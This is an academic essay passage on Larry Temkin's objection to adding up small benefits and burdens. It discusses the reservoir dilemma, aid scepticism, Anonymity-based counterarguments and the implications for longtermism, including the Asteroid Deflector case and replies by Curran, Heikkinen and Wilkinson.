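On the Disperse Additional Burdens View ("the View"), a larger burden spread thinly over vastly more people is generally better than a smaller one that falls heavily on a few. The View therefore supports Uhuru's dive. It also supports each of the other dives, because one more dive adds only 1 unit to anyone's burden, whatever everyone else does. But if all 30,000 people dive, each drinker ends up with three times the burden that a child would have had, and there are over thirty times as many drinkers as children. This outcome is clearly worse than if everyone had removed their watches.

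Someone who simply adds up the burdens faces no such conflict. Each dive imposes a hundred times the burden it prevents, and the same is true of all the dives together, so she opposes both one dive and 30,000. But she also has to say that Uhuru's dive makes things worse, even if Uhuru is the only rescuer and none of the drinkers would ever notice the pollution.

Parfit called situations like this Each-We Dilemmas, in which each person does what is best according to some theory, but together they do worse according to that theory. The most familiar example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners each do what is best for themselves and serve ten years apiece when they could have served two. Overfishing works similarly. The prisoners and fishermen are looking after themselves, but the people at the reservoir all want the best outcome for everybody, so becoming less selfish wouldn't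 help them.

Better coordination wouldn't help the rescuers either. Clark and Pummer contrast the reservoir case with an ordinary coordination problem, in which two people produce 10 units of good if both act, nothing if neither does, and a loss of 10 if only one does. If each expects the other to do nothing, both do nothing and miss the best result. They can solve this by agreeing to act, because if one acts, the other does best by acting too. The rescuers could agree to remove their watches, but according to the View, each would still have reason to break the agreement and dive straight in.

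The reservoir case is another spectrum argument. If we line up the outcomes from no dives to 30,000, the View implies that each is better than the one before, yet the last is worse than the first. That can't happen if "better than" is transitive. Clark and Pummer give a general proof for the Internal Aspects View, on which each outcome has one degree of goodness. If a group can bring about only finitely many outcomes, at least one of them is at least as good as all the others. If the group brings that one about, no member could have made things better by acting differently, because the group could also have brought about any outcome that would have resulted, and none of those is better. So the members can always all do what is best both individually and together.

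We can also think Uhuru should dive without accepting the View, perhaps because the child would otherwise be far worse off than any of the drinkers. If everyone starts out equally well off, that reason gets weaker as the pollution builds up. After 10,000 dives, each drinker has lost as much as a brain-damaged child would lose, and from then on, concern for the worst off favours protecting the water. On the View, the last dive is as good as the first, because only the size of each *additional* burden matters.

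### Angus Deaton's doubts about aid

Temkin uses the reservoir to interpret the economist Angus Deaton's criticism of foreign aid. In *The Great Escape* (2013), Deaton argues that poor countries need governments that respond to their citizens, and that foreign aid makes governments less responsive. A government that gets money from abroad depends less on taxes, so it has less reason to listen to taxpayers. It can leave schools and clinics to aid groups and blame those groups when services are poor. Corrupt officials can also take a share of the money and use it to stay in power.

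Temkin thinks that finding the aid groups that do more good than harm, and supporting only those, would not answer Deaton. One donation might save a life, and its effect on how the government treats any one citizen is too small to measure, so according to the View the donation makes things better. Yet a vast number of such donations might together leave a country with a worse government. Deaton could therefore accept that each donation does good and still think that donors are collectively doing harm. Temkin presents this as a possibility and admits that he has no evidence that donors are in this position.

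The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, thinks this lack of evidence is fatal. In *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism* (2019), he says Temkin's dilemma needs two assumptions. One is that a single donation does more harm than good once we add up all its tiny harms. The other is that many small harms can never outweigh a few large ones, at least when the difference in size is great enough. If a donation does more good than harm even when we count every tiny effect, a million similar donations will too.

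MacAskill argues that donations to the best health charities do pass this test. There is extensive evidence that bed nets prevent illness and death at low cost, and GiveWell has looked into possible side effects, such as people using nets for fishing and other funders withdrawing. Deaton himself praises health campaigns. International aid paid for a third of the effort to eradicate smallpox, and eradication has saved over 60 million lives since 1980. Picchio, reviewing Temkin's 2022 book, adds that Deaton worries mostly about how aid from governments affects economic growth, whereas effective altruists have mainly supported private health charities. Temkin suggests in a footnote that official and private aid differ only in degree, but Picchio points out that Temkin cites no literature to support this.

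These replies make Temkin's hypothesis less likely, but harms as small as the ones he has in mind are hard to rule out. Suppose a donation saves a young child, which is worth 116 units on GiveWell's scale, in a country of 50 million people. The donation would do more harm than good if each citizen lost slightly more than two millionths of a unit, the value of about 73 seconds of doubled consumption. No trial could detect so small a loss, and even with 10,000 such donations, each citizen would lose only the value of about eight and a half days of doubled consumption. National statistics might reveal the effect of all aid combined, but MacAskill says the econometric studies suggest a modest positive effect on growth, and that people who distrust those studies should be agnostic.

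The harms might also grow faster than the number of donations, for instance if a government can cope with a little aid but not with a lot. MacAskill thinks this is possible but sees no reason to believe it. Even if it were true, someone who adds up benefits and harms would not face Temkin's dilemma. If she knew enough about what others were giving, she would donate until the next donation would do more harm than good.

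Lechterman (2019), in *Being Good in a World of Uncertainty*, blames a narrow idea of effectiveness. A charity can look excellent if we measure only its direct effects on health, just as a diet of sugar looks excellent if we measure only how energetic people feel soon after eating. Lechterman wants evaluators to consider effects on a country's institutions as well. This would help donors who overlook political harms because nobody has measured them, but not a donor who accepts the View. She could know exactly how much harm her donation does and still think the harm is too thinly spread to outweigh a child's life.

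### Ten people and the principle of Anonymity

MacAskill also argues that many small harms together can sometimes outweigh large ones, relying on Clark and Pummer's argument from a principle called Anonymity. This principle says that how good an outcome is doesn't depend on which people are at which levels of well-being. An outcome with Ann at level 1, Beth at 10 and Cathy at 100 is just as good as one in which Ann and Cathy have swapped levels. Clark and Pummer ask us to compare two outcomes for the same ten people.

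| Person | Level in A | Level in B |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 3 |
| P2 | 2 | 4 |
| P3 | 3 | 5 |
| P4 | 4 | 6 |
| P5 | 5 | 7 |
| P6 | 6 | 8 |
| P7 | 7 | 9 |
| P8 | 8 | 10 |
| P9 | 9 | 11 |
| P10 | 10 | 2 |

Nine people are 2 units better off in B, and P10 is 8 units worse off. If we ignore who has which level and rank the levels from lowest to highest, A runs from 1 to 10 and B runs from 2 to 11. The person at each rank in B is better off than the person at the same rank in A, so anyone who accepts Anonymity should agree that B is better. But if 8 units is a substantial burden and 2 units is a relatively small one, the View implies that A is better, because A spreads a total burden of 18 units over nine people instead of placing a burden of 8 on one.

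We can extend Clark and Pummer's example. Starting from B, P9, who is now at the top, loses 8 units while everyone else gains 2. The same then happens to whoever is at the top next, until all ten people have taken a loss. The gains and losses are the same size at every step, so the View implies that every step makes things worse. Yet by the end, each person has lost 8 units once and gained 2 units nine times, and is 10 units better off than in A. Temkin could avoid contradiction by giving up transitivity, but a group that turned down each step because it made things worse would still miss an outcome that is better for all of them.

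The View applies when the small burdens fall on a "vastly larger number" of people, so Temkin could object that nine is not vastly more than one. But the example works with any number of people. Suppose a million people are at levels 1 to 1,000,000, where a unit is so small that the top level is an ordinary good life. The person at the top falls to level 2, and everyone else gains 2 units. One person loses nearly everything that made her life good, and 999,999 people gain something too small to notice. This is the kind of trade that the View opposes, yet the level at every position, from the worst off to the best off, again rises by 1 unit. After a million such steps, everyone is a million units better off.

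The larger example is awkward for both sides. Many people who readily prefer B in the ten-person table will hesitate to say that ruining one person's life for a million unnoticeable gains makes the outcome better. Defenders of Anonymity can reply that someone was already living at the bottom, and that it is no worse for this person to be there than for someone else to be. They can also say that imposing the loss would be wrong, since Anonymity concerns only which outcome is better.

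Temkin also qualifies the View by saying that it holds only "in general", so a single counterexample can't refute it. He could say that these rotations are exceptions, but he would then have to explain why the reservoir is not one too. If he allowed so many exceptions that each outcome could have a single degree of goodness, Clark and Pummer's proof would apply and the Each-We Dilemma would disappear. If he allowed fewer, the View would still conflict with the Internal Aspects View.

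Clark and Pummer also doubt that our reactions to the reservoir support the View. We may think that Uhuru should dive in because she is face to face with a child in an emergency, whatever the effects on the total. In real life the battery would probably do no harm, and stopping to think about it would be dangerous. We also tend to ignore small effects on large numbers of people, which Parfit regarded as a mistake. The other explanations of the lollipop judgement, such as the special importance of the worst off, are compatible with the Internal Aspects View.

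They conclude that Temkin's dilemma is less relevant to effective altruism than he suggests. Effective altruists treat the number of lives saved or children dewormed as an amount of good that does not depend on what else they could have done. This presupposes the Internal Aspects View, on which the dilemma cannot arise. It does not presuppose total utilitarianism, because we can score every outcome without using simple addition.

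That defends the project of effective altruism better than it defends the usual calculations. GiveWell multiplies a fixed value by the number of people and adds up the results, so the lollipop objection applies to its method, even though an effective altruist could use a different one. And if the Internal Aspects View conflicts with effective altruists' idea of goodness, someone who finds the View convincing may reject that idea. Clark and Pummer answer that nearly everyone finds the View very plausible once they understand it, and that nobody seems to have given strong enough reasons to abandon it.

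### Permissible and laudable, but not always best

Temkin does not conclude that people should stop supporting effective charities. In a July 2018 message that Clark and Pummer quote, he says that pursuing the effective altruist project is "likely to be both permissible and laudable", compared with most other things a person might do. But he doesn't think it will always be the *most* laudable thing to do, or that a truly good person would always, or even generally, be motivated by it.

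His reasons go well beyond the View. Temkin is a pluralist who thinks producing good outcomes is one of several things that matter morally. Picchio describes an example from the 2022 book in which a man is about to save a drowning child when he realises the water would ruin his expensive watch, which he can't take off. If he let the child drown, he could sell the watch and give the money to a charity that would save several other children. Most people think he should save the child in front of him. Since lives are at stake on both sides, this judgement doesn't involve adding up trivial benefits, and someone who always ranks outcomes by their totals could share it.

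Temkin similarly admires rescuers who search the rubble for days after an earthquake, although the money spent on the search would almost always do more good elsewhere. He also thinks donors should consider fairness, equality and justice, which a count of DALYs leaves out. People in rich countries may be partly responsible for the poverty of some people they could help. If so, they may have a special reason to help those people, even when the same money would prevent more DALYs among others whose poverty they did not help cause.

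## Vast numbers of future people and tiny chances

Far more people may live in the future than are alive now. Longtermists think that our effects on the far future matter greatly, and strong longtermists think they matter most. On the strong view, donors should often pass over people in need today to make it slightly more likely that humanity has a long and good future. The usual argument for this view relies on adding up far larger numbers than any bed-net calculation does, so it seems an obvious target for Temkin's objection.

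### The astronomical-stakes argument

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. That leaves room for 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Human extinction would prevent those lives, so on this argument, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ lives, or 100 million.

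The result is an expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Bostrom acknowledges that the argument assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when people live.

The number of possible future lives is much larger if our descendants leave the Earth. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) list scenarios that range from 10¹⁴ future lives, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. The largest scenarios account for almost all of the expected total, since even a 0.01% chance of a future with 10³⁶ lives adds 10³² lives to it. As a benchmark for helping people today, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that bed nets save a life for about $4,000. They assume expected value and total utilitarianism,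 and argue that the case for longtermism still holds if these assumptions are changed in several ways. But they allow that the case may depend on counting very small probabilities in full.

Calculations like these can multiply tiny benefits, tiny chances or vast numbers of full lives. Lollipops for Life directly concerns only tiny benefits, since nobody in it gains more than a lick. Someone who exists only because humanity avoided extinction gets a whole life. The lollipop case therefore gives no reason to think that a trillion flourishing lives would count for little if a donor could bring them about for certain. Temkin has argued that it is very important to try to ensure that high-quality life exists as far into the future as possible.

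### The Asteroid Deflector

Temkin's objection to longtermist reasoning in his 2022 book is mainly about tiny chances. He imagines a choice between two projects, using figures that he doesn't claim are realistic. One, Poverty Elimination, is certain to help 100 million people. It will give each of them 75 years at level 100 instead of 15 years at level −50, a life much worse than nothing. Each person gains 15 × 50 + 75 × 100 = 8,250 units, for a total of 825 billion.

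The other project is Asteroid Deflector. The chance that an asteroid will wipe out all life is one in 50 million each year, or one in 250,000 over the next 200 years. The deflector has a one in a thousand chance of working, so it makes humanity's survival more likely by four in a billion. If humanity does survive those 200 years, there is a 90% chance of a golden future, with 100 billion people alive at any time for 500 million years, all at level 200. The expected value of surviving is

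0.9 × 10¹¹ × 200 × (5 × 10⁸) = 9 × 10²¹ units

Four billionths of that is 36,000 billion units, over 43 times as much as Poverty Elimination provides.

Temkin then supposes that enough new money arrives to pay for Poverty Elimination after all. But there is a one in 20 chance that a crucial part of the deflector will fail, and a backup machine would guard against this. The backup's expected value is a twentieth of 36,000 billion, or 1,800 billion units, so it too is funded ahead of Poverty Elimination. When still more money arrives, donors learn that the backup has a 50% chance of failing. A second backup is worth 900 billion units, so Poverty Elimination is passed over for the third time. This second backup increases the chance of survival by one in ten billion.

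Temkin would choose Poverty Elimination every time. He accepts the arithmetic but denies that it settles what we ought to do. He writes that Expected Utility Theory is "a tool, nothing more". He also says there is good reason to devote significant resources to existential risks, which threaten humanity's whole future, and that expected value should partly guide how we spend those resources.

Effective altruists don't recommend anything like the deflector. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher whose thesis Temkin supervised, told him that work on nuclear weapons policy, artificial intelligence and threats to liberal democracy might do thousands or millions of times as much expected good as the deflector. Temkin replies that once donors had paid for all the better projects, the same reasoning would still imply that they should fund the deflector before helping the poor. That seems right, given his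 figures.

The figures depend heavily on two assumptions, however. Temkin stipulates that people who survive the next 200 years will be able to avoid later catastrophes. If humanity instead faced a 20% risk of extinction every century, it would last about 500 years on average, a millionth of the time he assumes. The deflector would then be worth roughly 36 million units, far less than Poverty Elimination. The calculation also assumes that future lives will be good. Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, doubts that we can know this about people who will live millions of years from now, because many kinds of forecast become unreliable within decades. Someone who thinks adding is always right could reject the deflector for either reason.

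### How a tiny chance becomes a tiny claim

Temkin gives only the totals, but his figures imply how much each person stands to gain. If people in the golden future live 200 years, 2.5 × 10¹⁷ of them will exist over 500 million years. Each life contains 200 × 200 = 40,000 units. The deflector makes each life more likely by 3.6 in a billion, which is four in a billion times the 90% chance of the golden future.

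| | Poverty Elimination | Asteroid Deflector |
|---|---|---|
| People who may benefit | 100 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Gain if the project succeeds | 8,250 units each | 40,000 units each |
| Increase in the chance of that gain | 100% | 0.00000036% |
| Expected gain | 8,250 units each | about 0.00014 units each |
| Total | 825 billion units | 36,000 billion units |

At level 200, 0.00014 units is the value of about 23 seconds of life. So if we judge the choice ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, it looks much like Lollipops for Life, because a great many people each have something trivial at stake while a much smaller number stand to lose or gain nearly everything.

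The resemblance disappears if we judge the deflector ex post, by how people fare in each possible result, because no result contains a crowd of people who each get 23 seconds. The deflector will almost certainly make no difference to anyone, but there is a one in 250 million chance that it will make possible an enormous number of long and happy lives.

This matters because Temkin's anti-additive principles rank outcomes, and the outcomes here contain no trivial benefits. Someone could accept everything he says about lollipops and still fund the deflector, by ranking the golden future as vastly better than a world without poverty and multiplying by the probabilities. To reject the deflector, they would need a further principle about risk or a limit on how good the golden future can be.

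### Limits on what one ideal can contribute

Temkin has proposed such a limit. He thinks that well-being, equality, justice and other ideals may each add only so much to how good an outcome is. In a 2022 interview on the podcast Then Do Better, he explains the idea by asking who is the best all-round gymnast. A gymnast who is terrible at everything except the parallel bars doesn't qualify, however superb she is on them. He used to call this the gymnastics model, and in *Rethinking the Good* he calls it the Capped Model.

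Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are four ideals, one of which is well-being, and each can contribute at most 25 points. An outcome that does fairly well on all four, with 15 points for each, scores 60. An outcome that does nothing for the three ideals other than well-being scores at most 25, however much well-being it contains.

A low enough cap on the combined value of people's well-being would stop the golden future from outweighing everything else. That future contains 10²² units of well-being. On Temkin's figures, Poverty Elimination would have the higher expected value if the combined value of those units were no more than about 2.3% of their sum.

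But under the same cap, relieving the misery of the poor could add nothing to the score for well-being. Suppose the golden future comes about even without the deflector. Well-being then reaches its limit whatever happens to the 100 million people in poverty. Huemer makes a similar complaint about headaches in ancient Egypt. Temkin could reply that relieving poverty also serves equality and justice, or that different kinds of well-being have separate limits. He presents the model as a sketch, admits that some cases cause problems for it, and says that a different model may be better.

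Putting a flourishing life in a higher class of goods than licks does not help against the deflector, because the future lives would also contain the higher goods. It may even strengthen the case for acting on tiny chances of saving lives. If saving a life is worth more than any number of licks, then in an expected-value calculation any chance of saving one, however small, is also worth more than any number of licks.

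### Ten patients and a hundred million people at risk

Others have argued against longtermism by appealing to what we owe to individuals. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) describes Arthur, a philanthropist who can fund either treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or research on the security of artificial intelligence. Funding the research would halve a one in a million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. On average, the research would save 50 lives, 40 more than the treatment.

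Without Arthur's help, each patient will die, while each citizen's risk of death will rise by only one in two million. Scanlon's original method compares people's claims one at a time, so it clearly favors the patients.

Some philosophers let weaker claims combine as long as each is strong enough to be relevant to the competing claims. Curran tests for relevance with an idea from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. Your claim is relevant to someone else's only if you would be allowed to put your own first. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a road, and crossing carries a tiny risk that a car will hit and kill him. He ought to cross. So a claim to avoid a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a claim to avoid near-certain death, and 100 million such claims can't combine to outweigh the patients'.

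An ex post view does not favor the research either, because the catastrophe would kill either everyone or no one, and the research is unlikely to save anybody. Curran therefore counts 100 million claims against death and discounts each one by how unlikely it is that the research will make the difference, which leaves each too weak to compete with the patients' claims. If each citizen's risk were instead independent of everyone else's, about 100 people would die without the research and about 50 with it, and Arthur could tell the patients that he was letting them die to save 50 others.

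Oddly, the view therefore protects citizens when the deaths would be scattered but not when the whole country would die at once, even though each citizen faces the same risk in both versions. Curran answers that expected numbers of deaths matter only when we can infer from them what will probably happen, and so what Arthur could say to the people he doesn't help.

One could avoid the result by deciding which claims are relevant before discounting them for improbability. A citizen's claim against death is clearly relevant to a patient's, and 100 million citizens' claims would outweigh ten patients' claims even after a very large discount. Curran objects by describing a new flight path over an island where one person lives. The path would save many passengers a lot of time, but with a tiny risk that a plane will fall on the islander. If we compare death with delay before we consider how unlikely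 the death is, the passengers' claims are irrelevant, and we could never allow the flights.

Curran asks only what Arthur owes to the people affected, not whether the research has the better expected result. Someone could agree that Arthur must treat the patients and still think the research would do more good. The argument therefore doesn't show that Temkin is right about which outcomes are better, though Curran thinks much of it would also apply to that question.

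Curran thinks the conflict could count as much against the theories that forbid adding as against longtermism, since those theories would also seem to rule out much ordinary work on natural disasters. Curran suggests there may be no consistent theory that both protects one person from being outweighed by many small claims and lets us attend to catastrophic risks.

### Troubles for views about individual claims

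Both ways of judging risk have problems. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, illustrates the problem with judging ex post using an example based on Johann Frick's work. A million children will die unless we vaccinate them. Under one programme, the vaccine will fail to protect 10,000 of them, and nobody can tell which. Under the other, it will kill 10,000 children with a known gene, whom we can already identify. The first programme seems clearly better, but ex post the two look the same, because 10,000 children die either way.

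The ex ante view gives the right answer in this case but faces problems in others. If we apply it strictly, we should save one patient who will otherwise certainly die rather than spare 100 million people an independent one-in-a-million risk of death each, even though about 100 of them will then die. Heikkinen notes that Frick avoids this conclusion by treating the strongest individual claim as only part of what makes an act right. But a large enough difference in expected deaths can then outweigh that claim, and longtermists can point to very large differences.

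Small reductions in risk can also add up. Suppose that a million donors could each either reduce the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point or save ten lives by buying bed nets. One donation to reduce the risk improves each living person's chance of survival by one in 100 million, which looks irrelevant compared with a child's life. But a million such donations improve everyone's chance by one in 100. Harry might well be allowed to refuse a risk that large, so the claims now seem relevant. With eight billion people alive, the donors would save 80 million lives on average, compared with ten million if they all bought nets. Yet if each donor considers only her own donation, they will all buy nets. The reservoir case has the same structure, but it involves small amounts of pollution instead of small improvements in safety.

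Temkin reports that MacAskill believes careful work on global catastrophes is more cost-effective than bed nets even if we count only deaths in the next 100 years. At $4,000 a life, a project that reduced the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would have to cost less than $320,000 to beat nets on that basis. If such projects exist, we don't need to count any future people to justify them. The chance that any one donation makes a difference would still be tiny, so MacAskill's argument doesn't answer Curran, though it does answer the complaint that longtermists neglect living people for the sake of people in the far future. The asteroid example is different, since four in a billion of today's population is only 32 people.

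### Are future lives small benefits?

Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism conflicts with anti-additive views even when the chances aren't tiny. In one case, Lisa has a million dollars and can either save one person's life or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments for hundreds of years and reach at least a million people. If she adds up the benefits, she may well set up the foundation. This is a lollipop case, because the benefits are small, nearly certain and spread over a long time, but it is unlike the projects that longtermists usually recommend. In a second case, which is closer to Arthur's, Sarah chooses between cash transfers to about a thousand poor households and artificial intelligence research that has a very small chance of greatly helping an enormous number of future people.

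Heikkinen suggests that human survival may resemble Lisa's foundation, because coming into existence is a benefit but a smaller one than escaping extreme poverty. This is hard to reconcile with Temkin's numbers, in which a future life contains 40,000 units and a poor person gains 8,250. A long and happy life is not a trivial good. The better reason for doubt is that people who never exist don't miss anything, so it is unclear whether they have any claim on us. Lollipops for Life doesn't raise this question about bringing people into existence.

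Greaves and MacAskill offer a more general answer to views about what we owe, arguing that when enough is at stake, ordinary moral limits on doing what is best give way, much as the rule against lying gives way when a lie would save ten people. Heikkinen replies that it matters what the stakes consist of. If we could prevent every broken nail in the history of the universe by leaving one person to die, the total at stake might be huge, but no one with a broken nail would have a serious complaint. This reply is good when the benefits are trivial but weaker when they are whole lives. Heikkinen nevertheless advises longtermists to argue against anti-additive views, since a longtermism that accommodated them would probably recommend very few real projects.

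### What it costs to reject longtermism

Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, argues that longtermism is much harder to escape than many critics think. These critics believe that it depends on total utilitarianism, so rejecting that view is enough to dismiss it. Wilkinson defends the modest claim that, in at least one possible case, a chance of one in a thousand or less of improving future lives is better than a certain improvement in the lives of everyone alive now. Wilkinson shows that anyone who denies this has to give up other principles that are hard to reject.

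One of the arguments begins with a case that involves no risk. In the first outcome, Ann, who is alive now, is at level 100, and two future people, Bo and Cy, are at level 10. In the second, Ann is at 10, and two different future people, Di and Ed, are at 100. Anonymity implies that the second outcome is exactly as good as a third, in which Ann and Bo are at 100 and Cy is at 10. The third outcome is better for Bo than the first and worse for no one. So, by transitivity, the second outcome is better than the first, even though it is worse for the only person alive now.

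Wilkinson then brings in risk through another spectrum argument, which starts with a great future that is certain to happen. If its chance falls by a tenth of a percentage point but the lives in it become vastly better, the prospect seems to improve. After 999 steps like this, a one in a thousand chance of an unimaginably good future is better than the certain great one, and so better than the certain benefit to people alive now. Someone who refuses a step must say that at some point no improvement, however large, is worth a tiny extra risk. Temkin could resist the argument by questioning transitivity, as he does in the case of torture and mosquito bites.

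Another of Wilkinson's results does not have transitivity as a premise. It relies mainly on Anonymity and on the principle that things our choice can't affect, such as how people fared in ancient Egypt, should make no difference to which option is better. Together with a very weak principle about worlds that contain only one person, these already imply that we should rank outcomes by some kind of sum. So people who reject adding altogether must already reject one of the premises. For them, the result is a reminder of what they have given up, but not a new reason to change their minds. The sum needn't use ordinary numbers, so someone who thinks that no number of licks can match a human life might be able to accept all the premises.

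Even if Wilkinson is right, donors need not build the deflector. The modest claim allows a chance as high as one in a thousand, which is 250,000 times four in a billion. It also implies only that one prospect is better, not that anyone has to choose it. Wilkinson concludes that critics would do better to dispute how many people will live in the future and how much we can do for them.
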